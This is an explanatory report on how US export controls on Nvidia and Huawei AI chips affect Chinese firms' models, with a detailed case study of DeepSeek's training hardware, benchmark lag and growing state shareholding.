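# How supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese firms affects the capability and state alignment of their models

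## Chips, export controls and what it means for a model to follow the state

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, develop large language models, AI systems that read and write text and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. Their best models trail the best American ones by some months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that as of late 2025 these companies trained overwhelmingly on American chips. These chips are accelerators, processors built for AI calculations, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022. The Chinese electronics company Huawei makes the main domestic alternative, the Ascend line, in much smaller quantities.

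A better Chinese model strengthens the party-state (the government and the Communist Party that directs it) only if the state uses or shapes the model, and Chinese AI firms differ a lot in how close they are to the state. Americans debating these restrictions tend to conflate the worry that more chips would give Chinese firms better models with the worry that better models would strengthen the party-state.

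### Why compute matters

Compute is the amount of calculation a developer has available or uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single multiplication or addition. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it handles text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. A standard rule of thumb for the cost of training is

$$C \approx 6 \cdot N \cdot D$$

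where $C$ is the number of FLOP, $N$ the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. When a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, which makes another 4. "Active" is there because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the parameters works on each token. The rule leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the later stage in which a model learns from its own graded attempts at problems, so a developer's real bill is higher, sometimes much higher.

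Under the rule, training a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm with 2,000 chips running at 35% of their rated speed would need about 30 days with Nvidia's H200, and about 200 days with the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market.

Running the finished model for users, called inference, depends more on the chips' memory than training does. To write each new token, the chips must fetch the active parameters from memory, about 40 gigabytes (GB) here at one byte per parameter, and do fairly little arithmetic with them. Eight H20s can fetch 32 terabytes (TB) per second and eight H200s can fetch 38.4, so the maximum writing speed for a single user is only 1.2 times as high on the H200s. Memory size matters too, because the chips must store all 600 billion parameters, including the inactive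 ones. The Institute for Progress likewise says that processing speed typically limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference.

That split has exceptions. A server that answers many users at once can reuse the data it fetches from memory, so its speed depends more on arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, points out in its analysis of Huawei's chips that reading a long prompt ("prefill") also takes a lot of arithmetic. Still, a firm with plenty of H20s and few stronger chips can serve a model quite well but will struggle to train the next one. It also has a reason to prefer mixture-of-experts designs, which use more memory but less arithmetic, because the H20 has ample memory but is weak at arithmetic. A change in chip supply could therefore plausibly alter the kind of model a firm builds as well as how good it is.

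### The chips compared

The table gives rated speeds in TFLOPS, trillions of FLOP per second, for "dense" arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Link speeds count both directions.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Speed relative to H100 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip links (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
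| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 2.3 | 180 | 8.0 | 1,800 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 2.3 | about 260 | 8.0 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780, at 16 bits | 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | 2,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 | 2,000 |

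The H100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet, and the B200 figures are one-eighth of those Nvidia (2026) gives for an eight-chip server. The memory and link figures for the H800 and H20 are the commonly published ones. The Ascend 950 figures are the planned ones that Huawei's Eric Xu announced in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, so its relative speed is based on 16-bit arithmetic for both chips. Its 780 TFLOPS is Xu's figure of 300,000 TFLOPS for a 384-chip system, divided by 384 and rounded.

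Huawei's newer chip, the 950, is slower at arithmetic than its older one. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says this may be a sign that Huawei cannot make strong chips in China. He suggests that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, may have illicitly made most or all of the older chip's dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating). Epoch AI offers a compatible explanation, which is that Huawei shrank the dies, probably because a Chinese factory with an older process spoils fewer small dies than large ones. The 950's two versions also reflect the shortage of fast memory. The 950PR has cheap, slow memory and suits reading prompts, while the 950DT has fast memory and suits training and writing answers.

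Both versions are now in use or close to it. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei's cloud service set 30 September 2026 as the date for renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China. The next chip, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *China's Huawei to launch two new AI chips in 2027* (2026).

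Rated speeds probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as the H100, although its rated speed is roughly 80% of the H100's. Epoch AI attributes such shortfalls to less mature software. Huawei does better at connecting chips, and its 384-chip system is much larger than Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Its bigger problem is volume. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s, compared with the equivalent of 23 million from Nvidia.

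Nvidia has meanwhile moved on from Blackwell to its next generation, Rubin. It rates a Rubin chip at 17,500 TFLOPS for dense 8-bit training, almost nine times the H200's rating.

Published comparisons of the H200 with the H20 differ by a factor of two. McGuire puts the H200 at over six times the H20's processing power. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts it at 13 times, based on 3,958 TFLOPS for the H200 and 296 for the H20. But a footnote in Nvidia's H200 data sheet (2023) marks the 3,958 figure as "With sparsity." Sparsity is a hardware shortcut that doubles the rated speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero. The H200's rating for ordinary dense arithmetic is half as high, at 1,979 TFLOPS.

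The H20's 296 appears to be a dense figure already. US regulators measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is dense speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) lists a TPP of 2,400 for the H20 and 15,800 for the H200. Dividing both by eight bits gives speeds of about 300 and 1,975 TFLOPS. The like-for-like ratio is therefore 6.7, rather than 13, which counts the shortcut only for the H200.

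Comparing speeds in different number formats can inflate a ratio in the same way. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but Hopper chips (the generation of the H100, H800, H20 and H200) cannot. The B300 looks nearly seven times as fast as the H200 if its 4-bit speed of 13,500 TFLOPS is compared with the H200's 8-bit speed, but it is only 2.3 times as fast when both use 8-bit numbers. The Institute for Progress preferred the 8-bit comparison because most training in December 2025 probably did not use 4-bit arithmetic. The larger ratio becomes fairer as developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic.

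### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued its first controls on AI chips in October 2022. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the controls applied only to chips with both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia therefore slowed the H100's links and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition, which brought the H800 under the controls, and Nvidia designed the H20 with a TPP just under a new threshold of 2,400. The H20 kept so much memory because the thresholds did not count it. In April 2025 the US government stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence, but in July it said it would grant licences. Chinese regulators then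 banned imports of the chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the H200 could go to China. A licence rule followed in January 2026, and another US rule came in November 2026.

### State ties and state alignment

State ties are the links through which the party-state can reward, direct or punish a firm. At least five kinds leave traces that an outsider can count:

- Shares and votes: the percentage that state funds own, and any board seat or veto that comes with it. A stake of 1% can carry a veto, so percentages alone mislead.
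- Party bodies: whether the firm has a Communist Party committee, and whether its members also run the business.
- Public contracts: how many, for how much money, and with which ministries, police forces or military units.
- Subsidised compute: cheap time in state-backed data centres, or vouchers from a city government that pay for it.
- Regulatory dependence: the approvals a firm needs to release a chatbot, list its shares or import chips.

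These ties do not add up to a single score. Every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public depends on regulators, so this dependence can explain differences between firms only where regulators treat them differently. Party committees are also common in large private companies, and the existence of one is weak evidence of anything.

State alignment is how far a model follows the aims of the party-state, and it has three parts. Political answers are what the model says, or refuses to say, on subjects the party-state treats as sensitive. Industrial compliance is how far the developer's choices of chips, openness and products follow state plans. State use is the use of the model by the military, the police or other state bodies. AI safety researchers usually use "alignment" to mean whether a system does what its developers or users intend.

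A model can follow the state in some respects and not in others. Imagine a start-up in Hangzhou whose chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings when a user asks in Chinese. The firm trained it on H800s, though officials had urged it to buy Ascend chips, and no army or police unit has ever run it. The model is closely aligned with the state in its political answers but poorly aligned on industrial policy. Suppose the firm then publishes the parameters for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do, and a provincial police bureau installs a copy. State use of the model has increased, though the firm has signed no contract, sold no shares and may not know about the installation.

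American export policy mainly aims to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave as the purpose of its October 2023 rule. That purpose does not cover what a chatbot says about Tiananmen.

Industrial compliance is the hardest of the three to measure, because a firm may do what a plan calls for reasons of its own. This is a particular problem with open release. Chinese state plans have promoted open-source software for years, and Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that interest in open models also rose around American policy shocks. They counted "forks", the copies programmers make of a code project in order to change it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by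 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted toward methods that save compute. This is an association, and new models that came out in the same weeks by coincidence could account for some of it. If it does reflect the controls, a firm that publishes its model might be following Beijing's plan, making up for a shortage of chips, or looking for developers abroad, and outsiders can't tell which from the release alone.

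### Two causal questions

One question is whether more compute makes a firm's models better or different in kind. The other is whether a firm with state ties, such as state shareholders and police contracts, ends up with a different model or different users than a firm without them, given the same extra chips.

Supplying advanced chips probably affects some parts of state alignment more than others. Teaching a model to refuse political questions takes very little compute compared with the original training, so a chip shortage is unlikely to have limited censorship. Supply is more likely to affect which chips a firm uses, since a firm that can buy H200s has less need for Huawei's Ascends. The Institute for Progress, however, expects American chips to add to Chinese supply rather than displace domestic ones, because Huawei cannot meet demand. State use could also rise, because a stronger or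 cheaper model is more attractive to all customers, including the police.

Testing any of this would ideally mean giving chips to some firms at random, and nobody will do that. What remains is to compare one firm before and after its supply changed, or to compare firms that have similar chips and different ties. At least four other things get in the way:

- Talent. Good researchers get more out of each chip, and they also prefer to work where there are chips, so a firm rich in both will make the hardware look more important than it is.
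- Money. It buys chips, staff and data together. State investors bring money too, which means a tie to the state can appear to improve a model when any investor's cash would have done the same.
- Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A firm that distils a stronger American model gains ability that its own training FLOP do not account for, and compute then looks less important than it is.
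- Open publication. When one laboratory publishes a method or a model, its rivals gain as well, including those with few chips. This narrows the gaps between firms, and it makes each firm's progress a poor guide to what its own chips did.

A firm's success can also lead to closer ties with the state. A firm that releases an impressive model attracts investors, chip allocations and official attention within months, so state ties measured afterwards may be a result of its success rather than a cause.

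## DeepSeek: from Nvidia's H800 to Huawei's Ascend

DeepSeek is a laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had set up. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips and took no outside money. Two years later, it reportedly plans to train its next large model on Huawei's chips, and state-owned companies hold a few percent of its shares. DeepSeek is a natural first case because its chips and its owners changed over the same period, but that also makes it hard to tell which change caused the other.

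### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, according to the release list of DeepSeek (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out long working before it answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually full account of the hardware. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. By the rule of thumb for training cost, that comes to

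$$6 \times 37 \text{ billion} \times 14.8 \text{ trillion} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Each chip therefore did about 343 trillion useful operations per second, which is 35% of the H800's peak for 16-bit (BF16) arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so the run reached only about 17% of the chips' theoretical peak.

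DeepSeek's chips were not weak, since the H800 differs from the H100 only in its slower links, but it had few of them by American standards. The report describes four main ways of getting more out of them:

- Mixture-of-experts reduced the arithmetic. A model of V3's size with every parameter active would have needed 18 times as much calculation, or more than two and a half years on the same cluster.
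- Latent attention saved memory. While a model writes, it keeps a "key-value cache", a store of numbers about every earlier token that it may need to consult. DeepSeek's version stores a compressed form and reconstructs the rest when needed. This mainly makes inference cheaper.
- 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) doubled the theoretical speed and saved memory. The danger is rounding error, because one extreme value can force a coarse scale on all its neighbours. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long sums, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 elements. In trials on two smaller models, the loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.
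- Overlapped communication hid the slow links. V3's "experts", the blocks of parameters it chooses among for each token, sit on different chips, and sending tokens to them would have taken about as long as the arithmetic itself. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, in which the chips calculate on one batch of data while they exchange another. It also sent each token to at most four servers.

Only part of this work addresses what the export controls changed. The H800's weakness is in the links inside a server, but DeepSeek's worst bottleneck was between servers, where each chip had 50 GB/s, compared with 160 GB/s inside. The controls did not affect the network between servers, and H100 clusters commonly have the same 50 GB/s. The H800 also has as much memory as the H100. DeepSeek's clearest response to the weakened links was to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's arithmetic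 across several chips and needs constant traffic between them. It saved enough memory elsewhere to do without it.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3 became famous for its low cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, including the later training stages, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It states that the figure excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component to see how much it contributed. Developing a design with as many new parts as V3 involves many ablations, as well as runs that fail.

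The figure is also based on hourly rental prices, although DeepSeek had its own cluster. At an assumed purchase price of $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million, excluding servers, networking and electricity. V3 also learned some of its reasoning by distillation from a model in the R1 series, and the figure does not appear to include that model's training. V3's post-training (the stage after the main run, in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason) used only 5,000 chip-hours, about 0.2% of the total.

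So repeating the final run costs roughly $5.6 million once somebody knows exactly what to do. For export policy, the number of chips a laboratory can run all year matters more, because laboratories learn most of what to do from the experiments.

### Did scarcity force DeepSeek to be efficient?

A popular view of V3 is that the controls backfired, because a shortage of chips pushed DeepSeek to invent methods that made the shortage matter less. This view has some merit. Engineers with unlimited chips would have less reason to rewrite how an H800 adds up numbers, and DeepSeek published its methods, so other firms gained from them too.

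But a method that halves the cost of a token is valuable to any company that sells tokens, even when chips are plentiful. DeepSeek had already used mixture-of-experts and latent attention in V2, its previous model, and both would have been attractive on H100s.

The more serious problem with the popular reading is that even if scarcity made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency, which is plausible, it does not follow that scarcity left DeepSeek no worse off. A method that gets twice as much from each chip also makes each additional chip twice as useful. *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), makes the related point that new demand can quickly use up whatever a more efficient model saves. If efficiency had replaced chips, DeepSeek could have held its computing budget steady after V3, but it roughly tripled that budget.

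### V4 and its computing bill

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. Another small model, V4.1-Flash, followed on 10 September. The sizes and token counts below come from DeepSeek's technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The last column uses the same rule of thumb as before.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training FLOP |
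|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

(V4.1-Flash's total includes 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory. It uses only 8 billion active parameters to read a prompt, but the estimate uses the 16 billion that it needs to write.)

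At the speed of the V3 run, training V4-Pro on the same 2,048 H800s would have taken about 160 days. DeepSeek probably had more chips by then, or faster ones. V4-Flash took less computation to train than V3, yet its base model beat the base model of V3.2, a December 2025 successor to V3, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests.

V4's main technical advance is in handling texts of up to a million tokens. This matters for agents, models that accumulate a lot of text as they work through long tasks. V4 merges groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries in its key-value cache. Some layers then use only the most relevant entries, while others merge much larger groups and use all the entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. V4-Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic and 7% as much cache.

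### Which chips trained V4?

Nobody outside DeepSeek and its suppliers seems to know for certain which chips trained V4. Within hours of the preview, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of the training of the smaller model, V4-Flash, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) described the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips as unknown. Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely by training on Ascends, which is more than Huawei claimed.

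An unnamed senior Trump administration official gave Reuters a very different account, saying DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips. At the time, those were Blackwell chips, which no firm may legally ship to China. Reuters could not find out how the official got this information. If the claim is right, smuggled or otherwise diverted hardware helped produce the strongest Chinese model of the spring, and V4 is poor evidence of what a firm can do without restricted chips.

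DeepSeek's V3 report names the H800s in a section headed "Compute Clusters", but the table of contents for its V4 report lists no such section. The V4 report mentions Ascend in a passage about sending tokens between experts. DeepSeek tested its new scheme for this on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and it ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as simpler code on general inference work. This shows that the scheme ran on Ascends, but not that DeepSeek trained V4 on them. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) nonetheless treats the test on both chips as a milestone, though the word "symbolic" in its title is about right given this evidence.

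Other details suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips. To make training runs exactly repeatable, it gave each "SM" its own storage during the backward pass, the step in which a model learns from its errors. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the processing units on its chips. The version of the expert code that DeepSeek published in April was also written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. DeepSeek probably used Nvidia chips for most of V4's training and Ascends for some of the work on Flash. These details fit both Hopper and Blackwell chips, so they neither support nor undermine the official's claim.

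DeepSeek had reportedly tried to train on Huawei's chips before. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascends after it released R1, but that the company could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

A shortage of chips may not have been the main obstacle. Ten thousand Ascend 910Cs running at 35% of their rated speed could do V4-Pro's main training in about 41 days, and Huawei makes far more than ten thousand a year. But thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, and one failing chip or link can stop them all. The software also has to make the chips reach a useful share of their rated speed. V3's training run on Nvidia hardware finished without a rollback to an earlier saved state, and Huawei has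 yet to show similar reliability on a run of this size.

### Ascend for inference and post-training

Huawei's chips have worked much better for inference. *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), a Chinese news-agency story on the finance portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), describes how this began, drawing on a book about Ascend by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University. On 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, Huawei's leaders ordered its cloud division to support DeepSeek. Over the next two days of the lunar new year holiday, the two companies got V3 and R1 running on more than 3,000 Ascend chips in a data centre in Guizhou province. When V4 came out, Huawei announced support across its whole range. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* adds that Huawei had also adapted its A3 system, which it designed for very large training runs.

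Even so, DeepSeek told customers in April that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle. The shortage therefore affected inference as well as training. DeepSeek said it expected to cut the price sharply once systems with the Ascend 950 shipped in volume in the second half of the year. But when the finished version of V4-Pro arrived in mid-August, DeepSeek raised its overall prices and began charging different rates for peak and quiet hours, 钛媒体 reports.

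Post-training is between inference and full training in difficulty. In June 2026 the Shenzhen city government announced that a team from Huawei, a Shenzhen college, a local university and a city data institute had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). According to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026), Chinese chips generally cope well with inference but struggle with training.

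The post-training is a real achievement, since the model and its training data structures must fit across the memory of many chips that constantly exchange results. But it is weak evidence about full training, which takes far more computation. Post-training accounted for only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, and 1,000 910Cs running at 35% of their rated speed would need more than 13 months for V4-Pro's main run. It may be more interesting that a city-backed team did this work. Because DeepSeek publishes its parameters, the team could retrain its best model without a contract or a share in the company.

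### How far behind was V4?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, evaluates AI models for the US government. It tested V4-Pro in April 2026, called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about 8 months behind the American frontier.

CAISI's method comes from the statistics of exams, where test designers call it item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model solves the task is

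$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates model abilities and task difficulties by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. On its ability scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that on a task V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The lag is the roughly 8 months between the releases of GPT-5 and V4-Pro, which had similar scores.

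| Benchmark (% solved) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
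| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek estimated in its *DeepSeek-V4* report that V4-Pro trailed the best models by about 3 to 6 months on standard reasoning tests. CAISI's summary makes DeepSeek sound bolder by saying that the company's published results would put V4-Pro level with models only 2 months old.

Most of the disagreement comes from three rows of the table. V4-Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 or within 5 points of it on six benchmarks, but trails by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. None of those three appeared in DeepSeek's report, and CAISI kept PortBench private, so no developer could have trained on it. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 toward familiar public tests, or V4 may be worse at these kinds of task. Either would matter to someone who wants to use it on a new problem.

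The 8-month figure deserves some caution. The method assumes that models differ along one scale of ability, which fits V4's uneven results badly. In the nine-benchmark set above, abstract reasoning has one benchmark and mathematics has three, so if each domain has equal weight, ARC-AGI-2 counts for three times as much as each mathematics test. The mathematics tests are also nearly useless for measuring a gap, because GPT-5.5 gets almost everything right. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and a fixed budget of tokens, which is fair in one sense but ignores that users of a cheaper model can afford more attempts. V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on 5 of 7 benchmarks. Outsiders also cannot check CAISI's private tests, and CAISI is part of a government that has a stake in the result.

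CAISI took the sensible precautions of choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. A lag of 3 to 8 months seems fair, with the higher end more likely for unfamiliar tasks. The estimate does not measure how much of the lag is due to chips.

### After V4

V4.1-Flash is the best evidence of what DeepSeek has done since with limited hardware. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, its base version roughly matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the rule of thumb, it took less than half as much computation to train. DeepSeek credits better training data as well as the model's design. Post-training used more data, more practice tasks and more attempts at them, but no new algorithms.

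Much of the design work went into reducing memory use. The part of the key-value cache that must stay in a chip's fast memory now takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. A million tokens therefore take 0.9 GB, compared with nearly 400 GB for the first model, or the memory of three Ascend 910Cs. DeepSeek presents this as a way to make long tasks cheaper on any hardware. It would be especially useful in China, where fast memory is one of the main limits on Huawei's chip output.

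DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash beats Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on several agent benchmarks, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests (China Economic Review, *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model*, 2026). OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, a week earlier. DeepSeek concedes that its model trails the largest models on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. It released a refreshed version on 17 October, which it says has "stronger benchmark performance, faster task completion, and shorter outputs" (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026).

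DeepSeek is training a larger model with 2 trillion parameters and plans to reach 8 trillion, according to a report by The Information cited in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026). The report also says DeepSeek intends to rely on domestic chips, especially Ascends, for future training. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a November report by STAR Market Daily that V5 would be the model to make the switch. The news-agency story on 东方财富网 says that the plan covers pre-training, the main and most expensive stage, and that DeepSeek had until now used Ascends mainly for inference.

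These reports rely on unnamed people in the supply chain, and the plan could fail, as the 2025 attempt did. But there is more evidence of preparation this time, and it goes well beyond what a firm would need to do just to please officials. On 30 September DeepSeek published Ascend versions of its basic software, including the libraries for matrix arithmetic, attention and communication between chips, to match the ones it had already published for Nvidia.

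### Who owns DeepSeek

At the time of V3, DeepSeek had none of the state shareholders that many Chinese technology firms have. Liang said it had enough money and did not want outside investors. But on the day R1 came out, he attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang, so officials must have invited him before the model became famous. Four weeks later, he was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi Jinping in Beijing.

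DeepSeek received its first outside money in June 2026. Li (2026) reports in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* that the company raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. The article's subtitle describes DeepSeek as keeping "investors close and control closer". According to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026), Liang personally put in about 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Others, including China's national AI investment fund, put in smaller sums.

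The national fund reportedly holds only 0.28% of DeepSeek. That is consistent with state investors supplying 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the round, for a company worth 350 to 400 billion. But the fund was reportedly the only outside investor to receive voting rights. Tencent paid about ten times as much and got none. The fund's stake is too small to outvote Liang, so its votes probably matter more for giving it a formal say in the company than for giving it control.

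A much larger round followed in the autumn, for 105.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied about 27% of it, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), an article on the technology site DoNews that relays The Information. They include the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities. The round's investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If state investors hold 27% of the partnership, they own about 4.7% of DeepSeek through this round. DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms, so it is unclear whether any of the state investors have voting rights.

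Some of the other new shareholders tie DeepSeek to the domestic chip industry. They include SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, and the memory maker CXMT. High-Flyer had earlier taken part in CXMT's own share offering. DeepSeek has also hired Citic Securities to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai, which would give regulators another decision to make about the company.

Governments are meanwhile tightening control over DeepSeek's models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a US order that bars DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement, and a Chinese draft rule that would require developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Open-source technology would get automatic approval under the draft, so the rule might change little for DeepSeek at first, but it would allow Beijing to withhold approval later.

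### Scarcity, capital or official pressure?

Scarcity looks like the best explanation for DeepSeek's change of chips. Officials reportedly encouraged the change in 2025, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia when the Ascends did not work. Since then, Nvidia's chips have become more expensive, and Huawei has released a newer one. 钛媒体 cites an October report by the investment firm a16z that rental prices for H200s and B200s had risen markedly during the year. A company in that position would want a second supplier whatever its government thought. Official pressure probably contributed a little, and a larger role is difficult to rule out because a firm that gives in to officials has good reason to describe the decision as technical.

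DeepSeek's need for capital explains why it sold shares, but explains less well why it sold them to the state. Investors wanted more of the autumn round than DeepSeek had first offered, so private money could presumably have replaced much of the state's contribution. The state also got the only outside votes in the round, which a 2% contribution does not normally buy. The simplest explanation is that the national fund asked for the votes, or that Liang thought granting them was worthwhile for the official goodwill. DeepSeek depends on Beijing for a stock-market listing, its chatbot licence and permission to buy H200s.

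The scarcity of chips may also be connected to DeepSeek's ownership. According to the account 杨 relays, DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the second round, partly because high-end Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive and partly as protection against an AI bubble bursting. If so, the shortage of American chips increased the amount of money DeepSeek needed, and state companies supplied over a quarter of it. Denying DeepSeek chips may thus have brought it closer to the state, the opposite of what supporters of the controls would want. But this rests on one report of the company's motives, and an ambitious laboratory would have needed a lot more money by 2026 anyway.

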